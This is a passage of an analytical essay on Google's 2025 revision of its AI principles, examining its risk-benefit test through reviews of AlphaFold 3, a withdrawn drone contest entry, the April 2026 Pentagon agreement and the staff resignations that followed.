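The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, objected the next day in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). It criticised the "imprecise commitments" that had replaced the old promises and called on Google to put preventing harm before profit. EPIC also noted that the change came shortly after President Trump had overturned his predecessor's executive order on safe AI.

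The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights published *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) a day later. The centre called the new mention of human rights "almost meaningless", though it accepted that some people might find the change cosmetic. Its examples of the surveillance at stake included facial recognition used against Uyghurs in China and anti-government protesters in Russia. It also observed that the EU's AI Act, which bans or restricts many such systems, does not apply to military uses. This weakens Google's appeal to common standards, because one of the most important of them does not cover the area where the weapons ban used to apply.

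Both organisations concentrated on weapons, surveillance and human rights. Three US senators, Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch, also raised the overall harm clause. In a letter to Pichai on 19 February 2025, they asked whether Google was developing or had deployed any AI technologies that "could cause or are likely to cause overall harm", and how it would reduce the risks (Office of Senator Markey, 2025).

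The senators quoted only the clause's first sentence, which made it look like a flat ban. Their "could cause" was also broader than the original wording, and a cautious company might have to concede that it covers many of its products. They complained that the blog post gave no guidelines on which types of technology Google would develop. This was mostly justified, since nobody can tell from the post's balancing test which types Google will refuse. It was slightly unfair because Manyika and Hassabis had restated that test and the commitment to international law.

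The senators' last question, perhaps their most useful, was whether Google would consult workers, experts and affected communities about any AI work that conflicted with the 2018 principles. If Google had agreed, the old list would have remained in use as a test for when to consult them. The senators wanted answers by 7 March 2025, but Google does not appear to have published any.

Google had never promised to keep the list unchanged. Pichai spoke in 2018 of a willingness to adapt, and later copies of the exclusions ended with a warning that the list "may evolve" as Google's experience deepened. But removing the whole list goes beyond what "evolve" suggests. In 2025 Google mentioned its experience and research but didn't explain what it had learned from them about weapons, surveillance or overall harm.

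### The wording in late 2026

The 2025 text still appears to be in force. ConductAtlas captured the balancing sentence on 24 September 2026 and, as of its last successful check on 21 October, had recorded no change since it began monitoring the page. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes the company's work as still guided by the principles it updated in 2025. In October 2026 a spokesperson told the BBC that Google reviews public-sector contracts for compliance with its AI principles, according to the report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

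Google has since added a paragraph to its *Our AI Principles* page on how it applies the text. Google says it identifies risks through research, outside experts and red teaming (attacking its own systems to find their weaknesses). It then tests the systems against benchmarks for safety, privacy and security, and builds in protections. The paragraph doesn't mention a step for comparing the benefits with the risks.

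In July 2026, Google's developer site for China still displayed all four exclusions, including the overall harm clause, in English and Chinese, probably because nobody had updated the page. The Chinese wording is closer to "widespread harm" than "overall harm". These are different tests, because a product can harm people in many places and still do more good than harm.

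## How the risk-benefit test has been used since 2025

Google still publishes annual reports on how it governs its AI. The *Responsible AI Progress Report* came out in February 2025, the month Google revised its principles, and describes the balancing test as "core" to them. Most of the report covers how Google finds and reduces risks.

### Who applies the test

In 2025 Google described a system of launch requirements and leadership reviews. Every model had to meet requirements on training data, performance, safety, privacy and security. The requirements for applications depended on the product and its users. For example, a tool that generates audio or video had to include a reliable way to identify its output as AI-made, such as Google's watermark SynthID. Executives with expertise in responsible AI then assessed "evaluation results, mitigations, and risks" and decided whether to launch.

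Benefits are missing from that list. Perhaps Google took them for granted, since a company rarely builds a product it considers useless. But the report's example of Gemma, a family of open models, also covers only risks. Google found Gemma's test results "within acceptable thresholds" for child safety, the leaking of personal data, large-scale harm and other risks. A threshold like this limits risk regardless of the benefits, so it is stricter than a balancing test when a product is very useful and more lenient when a product is nearly useless.

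A year later, Google's *Progress Report* (2026) named some of the bodies involved. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models. Applications built on those models go through central expert risk reviews and several more specialised forums. The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and board members of Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes recommendations on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Google doesn't describe the council as having any power to stop a launch.

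According to Google, reviewers ask before a launch whether the safeguards "appropriately mitigate" the risks or the product needs more protection. By this description, Google usually responds to a bad result by adding a safeguard rather than refusing the launch. Neither report names a project that Google turned down because its risks outweighed its benefits. Google's earlier reports did describe a few products it held back, such as general-purpose facial recognition.

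Both reports are about launches, and neither explains how Google reviews customer contracts. They don't mention the committee of four executives that Google Cloud used to have for its custom AI deals, a successor to that committee, or the ATRC, the council that used to decide the hardest cases.

### AlphaFold 3

The most detailed weighing of risks and benefits in either report is the case study of AlphaFold 3, an AI model that predicts the structures of molecules and how they interact. The model could speed up drug discovery, but Google also studied whether it might endanger biosecurity, the protection of people against dangerous germs and toxins.

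Google consulted more than 50 outside experts in fields such as virology, DNA synthesis and national security while developing AlphaFold. It then worked with outside experts to identify the possible benefits and risks of AlphaFold 3 and analyse the likelihood and impact of each. Google and the experts also compared the model with other AI tools for biology and with the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of molecular structures. A council of senior Google experts on responsibility and safety reviewed the assessment and gave feedback. Google released the model in May 2024 and made most of its abilities available for free.

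The comparison with existing tools, which applies the uniqueness factor from 2018, is perhaps the most useful step. If a malicious user could already get the same information elsewhere, AlphaFold 3 adds little risk, however dangerous the information is.

Google published the procedure but didn't say which risks the experts found, how likely they thought those risks were, or by how much the benefits outweighed them. Readers therefore can't tell from this case what "substantially" means in practice. AlphaFold 3, Google's best published example of weighing risks against benefits, also came out nine months before the revision, so the reviewers must have worked under the 2018 principles, including the overall harm clause.

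### The "north star" and the drone contest

Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's vice-president of global affairs, applied the test to military work at a staff meeting in January 2026. Business Insider obtained a recording and reported on it in March. According to Claw Times, which summarised that report, Lue said Google had a "robust process" for checking defence partnerships against its AI principles, and that the "north star" of that analysis was "whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks".

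Lue mentioned talks with governments about cybersecurity and biosecurity. These were easy examples, since few people object to defending hospitals against hackers. TechSpot reports that Lue also said Google was "leaning more" into national security work. Hassabis said at the same meeting that he was "very comfortable" with the approach.

A harder case followed within weeks, involving a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for swarms of autonomous drones that obey voice commands. Google withdrew its entry on 11 February, after it had advanced. Records show that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Turner's essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Google told the Pentagon that it withdrew because of a lack of "resourcing".

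The drone project appears to be the only publicly known case since 2025 in which Google gave up a military project after an ethics review. Turner, who is otherwise very critical of Google, accepts it as evidence that the reviews sometimes affect what the company does. But the reviewers' reasoning is not public. They may have found the risks too large for the benefits, or they may have rejected the drones much as the deleted weapons ban would have.

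### The Pentagon agreement of April 2026

In late April 2026, Google signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its AI models for classified work. The full contract is not public, but Turner's essay quotes press reports of the main terms, each of which affects the balancing test.

| Reported term | Consequence for the test |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use the AI for "any lawful government purpose" | Google has to judge a huge range of uses in advance |
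| The AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control" | The risk falls only if the Pentagon respects this limit |
| Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions | Google can't block a lawful use that proves more harmful than expected |
| Google must help adjust safety settings and filters at the government's request | The customer can ask for weaker safeguards after the review |

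Turner considers the "should not" wording non-binding and therefore weaker than the terms OpenAI obtained. The limit also covers only *domestic* surveillance, and it permits autonomous weapons, including target selection, if human oversight is "appropriate", which the reported terms do not define.

Google appears not to have published any assessment of the agreement, and its 2026 report came out two months before it. Many of its own researchers were not kept informed either. In Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, one of them said that senior managers had repeatedly insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon's demands.

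Turner asks how Google can weigh benefits against harms when it can't know what the "lawful purposes" will be. This objection is strong but not decisive, because people often weigh uncertain outcomes, and Google could estimate what the Pentagon is likely to do with a language model. Much of that use may be routine. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that Google had already supplied AI agents to the Pentagon's three million staff for unclassified work.

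But a bad use can pass when it is assessed together with good ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that classified office work has benefits of 100 and risks of 20, while help with choosing targets has benefits of 50 and risks of 50. If benefits must again be at least twice the risks, the targeting work fails on its own, but the two uses pass together, with benefits of 150 and risks of 70. Reviewers had only a single use to judge in the drone contest, while an agreement covering every lawful purpose encourages this kind of combined calculation.

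A mistaken estimate is also harder to correct on a classified network. Google monitors how people use AlphaFold 3 and what effects it has. But according to Particle.news' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Work as 600+ Employees Urge Ban*, more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified Pentagon work, arguing that Google would lose track of how its AI was used once it ran on secret systems. Managers replied that Google was only providing access to its commercial models through an API. In an appendix to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner calls this reply misleading because he thinks the models probably run on military servers with no connection back to Google, though he admits this is a guess.

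### Google's defence

Kent Walker, who heads global affairs at Alphabet, told staff that Google would keep supporting defence agencies responsibly. Particle.news reports that Walker named the same two limits that appear in the contract, on domestic mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons without human oversight. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable use policy. If it reviewed this agreement, reviewers presumably concluded that the benefits substantially outweighed the foreseeable risks. Google has not said what those benefits and risks were.

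Google can also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms (Fortune, 2026). On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). With so many suppliers, Google's choice alone probably had little effect, good or bad. But each of the eight companies could make the same argument, so all of them could sign a deal that none would defend if it were the only supplier.

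Refusing would also have been risky for Google. After Anthropic rejected the "any lawful purpose" terms, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered its own contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Because the principles still don't specify whose benefits count, Google could count avoiding such a penalty as a benefit of signing, which would make the test easier to pass when a customer threatens the company. There is no public evidence that Google did this.

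### The resignations

Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026. Before the deal, he had written a 25-page proposal that combined two fixed limits with a case-by-case review. One limit required human control over each use of force. The other barred using AI to turn bulk data into intelligence on people not already under investigation. The proposal still allowed logistics and defences against incoming munitions.

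If a government insisted on "all lawful use", the company would ask for the legal memoranda behind the intended uses and decline any use that didn't meet its standards. In the invented example, reviewers would then have to judge the targeting work separately from the office work. A seven-member review body would have advised on the contracts and reported to employees every year.

Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Their junior colleagues seemed enthusiastic, but the senior staff never gave him an answer. The Pentagon might well have rejected the proposal anyway, since in January it had given its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use". Turner replies that Google could then have walked away. This is a fair point, because a balancing test means little if the company can't turn down a deal.

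Turner's criticism of Hassabis is partly about the principles themselves. He writes that Hassabis "told us nothing had changed", but the only such statement he quotes is from the April 2025 TIME interview, and the essay doesn't document a separate assurance to staff.

Turner also argues that Hassabis's preference for trusted insiders over fixed rules produced no binding limit in the Pentagon deal. He cites a similar argument in *Trust is not Governance*, an essay by Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who also later resigned. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* calls for binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve.

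Turner's own plan also relied on one person, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, who was to appoint the review body. Dean left in August 2026 to found a start-up. The same month, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned on 20 October 2026. Her objection is closest to Google's own test. In her farewell letter, quoted by Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society". She thought racing to deploy AI agents in today's world would "definitely be a net evil".

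Like Google, Liguori weighs good effects against bad ones, but she reaches the opposite conclusion, partly because she considers general-purpose AI as a whole, in a world where armies also use it. Google's reviewers assess one launch or contract at a time. Each launch could pass Google's test while the technology as a whole did more harm than good, for example if the launches together sped up an arms race. The first sentence of the 2018 clause, which excluded technologies "likely to cause overall harm", was broad enough to cover general-purpose AI as a whole. The 2025 test is about "models and applications", so it fits Google's case-by-case reviews better.

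Liguori, like Google, offers no estimate of the benefits and risks, so outsiders can't check either conclusion. She also objects to helping to kill people at all, even if the benefits outweigh the risks. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that she opposes Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021. The contract bars both companies from denying their services to particular Israeli government bodies. As with the Pentagon deal, Google gave up much of its power to act if its first estimate proved wrong.

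Other employees want to change who weighs the risks against the benefits. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind workers seeking to unionise have asked for an independent ethics body and a right to refuse work on moral grounds. Google has instead moved DeepMind's responsibility team to global affairs, which Walker runs. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team will lose independence and access. Walker has publicly defended a military contract, and any team members who help to review such contracts will now report to him.

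Outsiders may learn more from people who leave Google. Its employment terms include a lifetime ban on disparaging the company, but an executive told UK staff in early November 2026 that Google would not enforce the ban against former employees who criticise the company, according to Breese.
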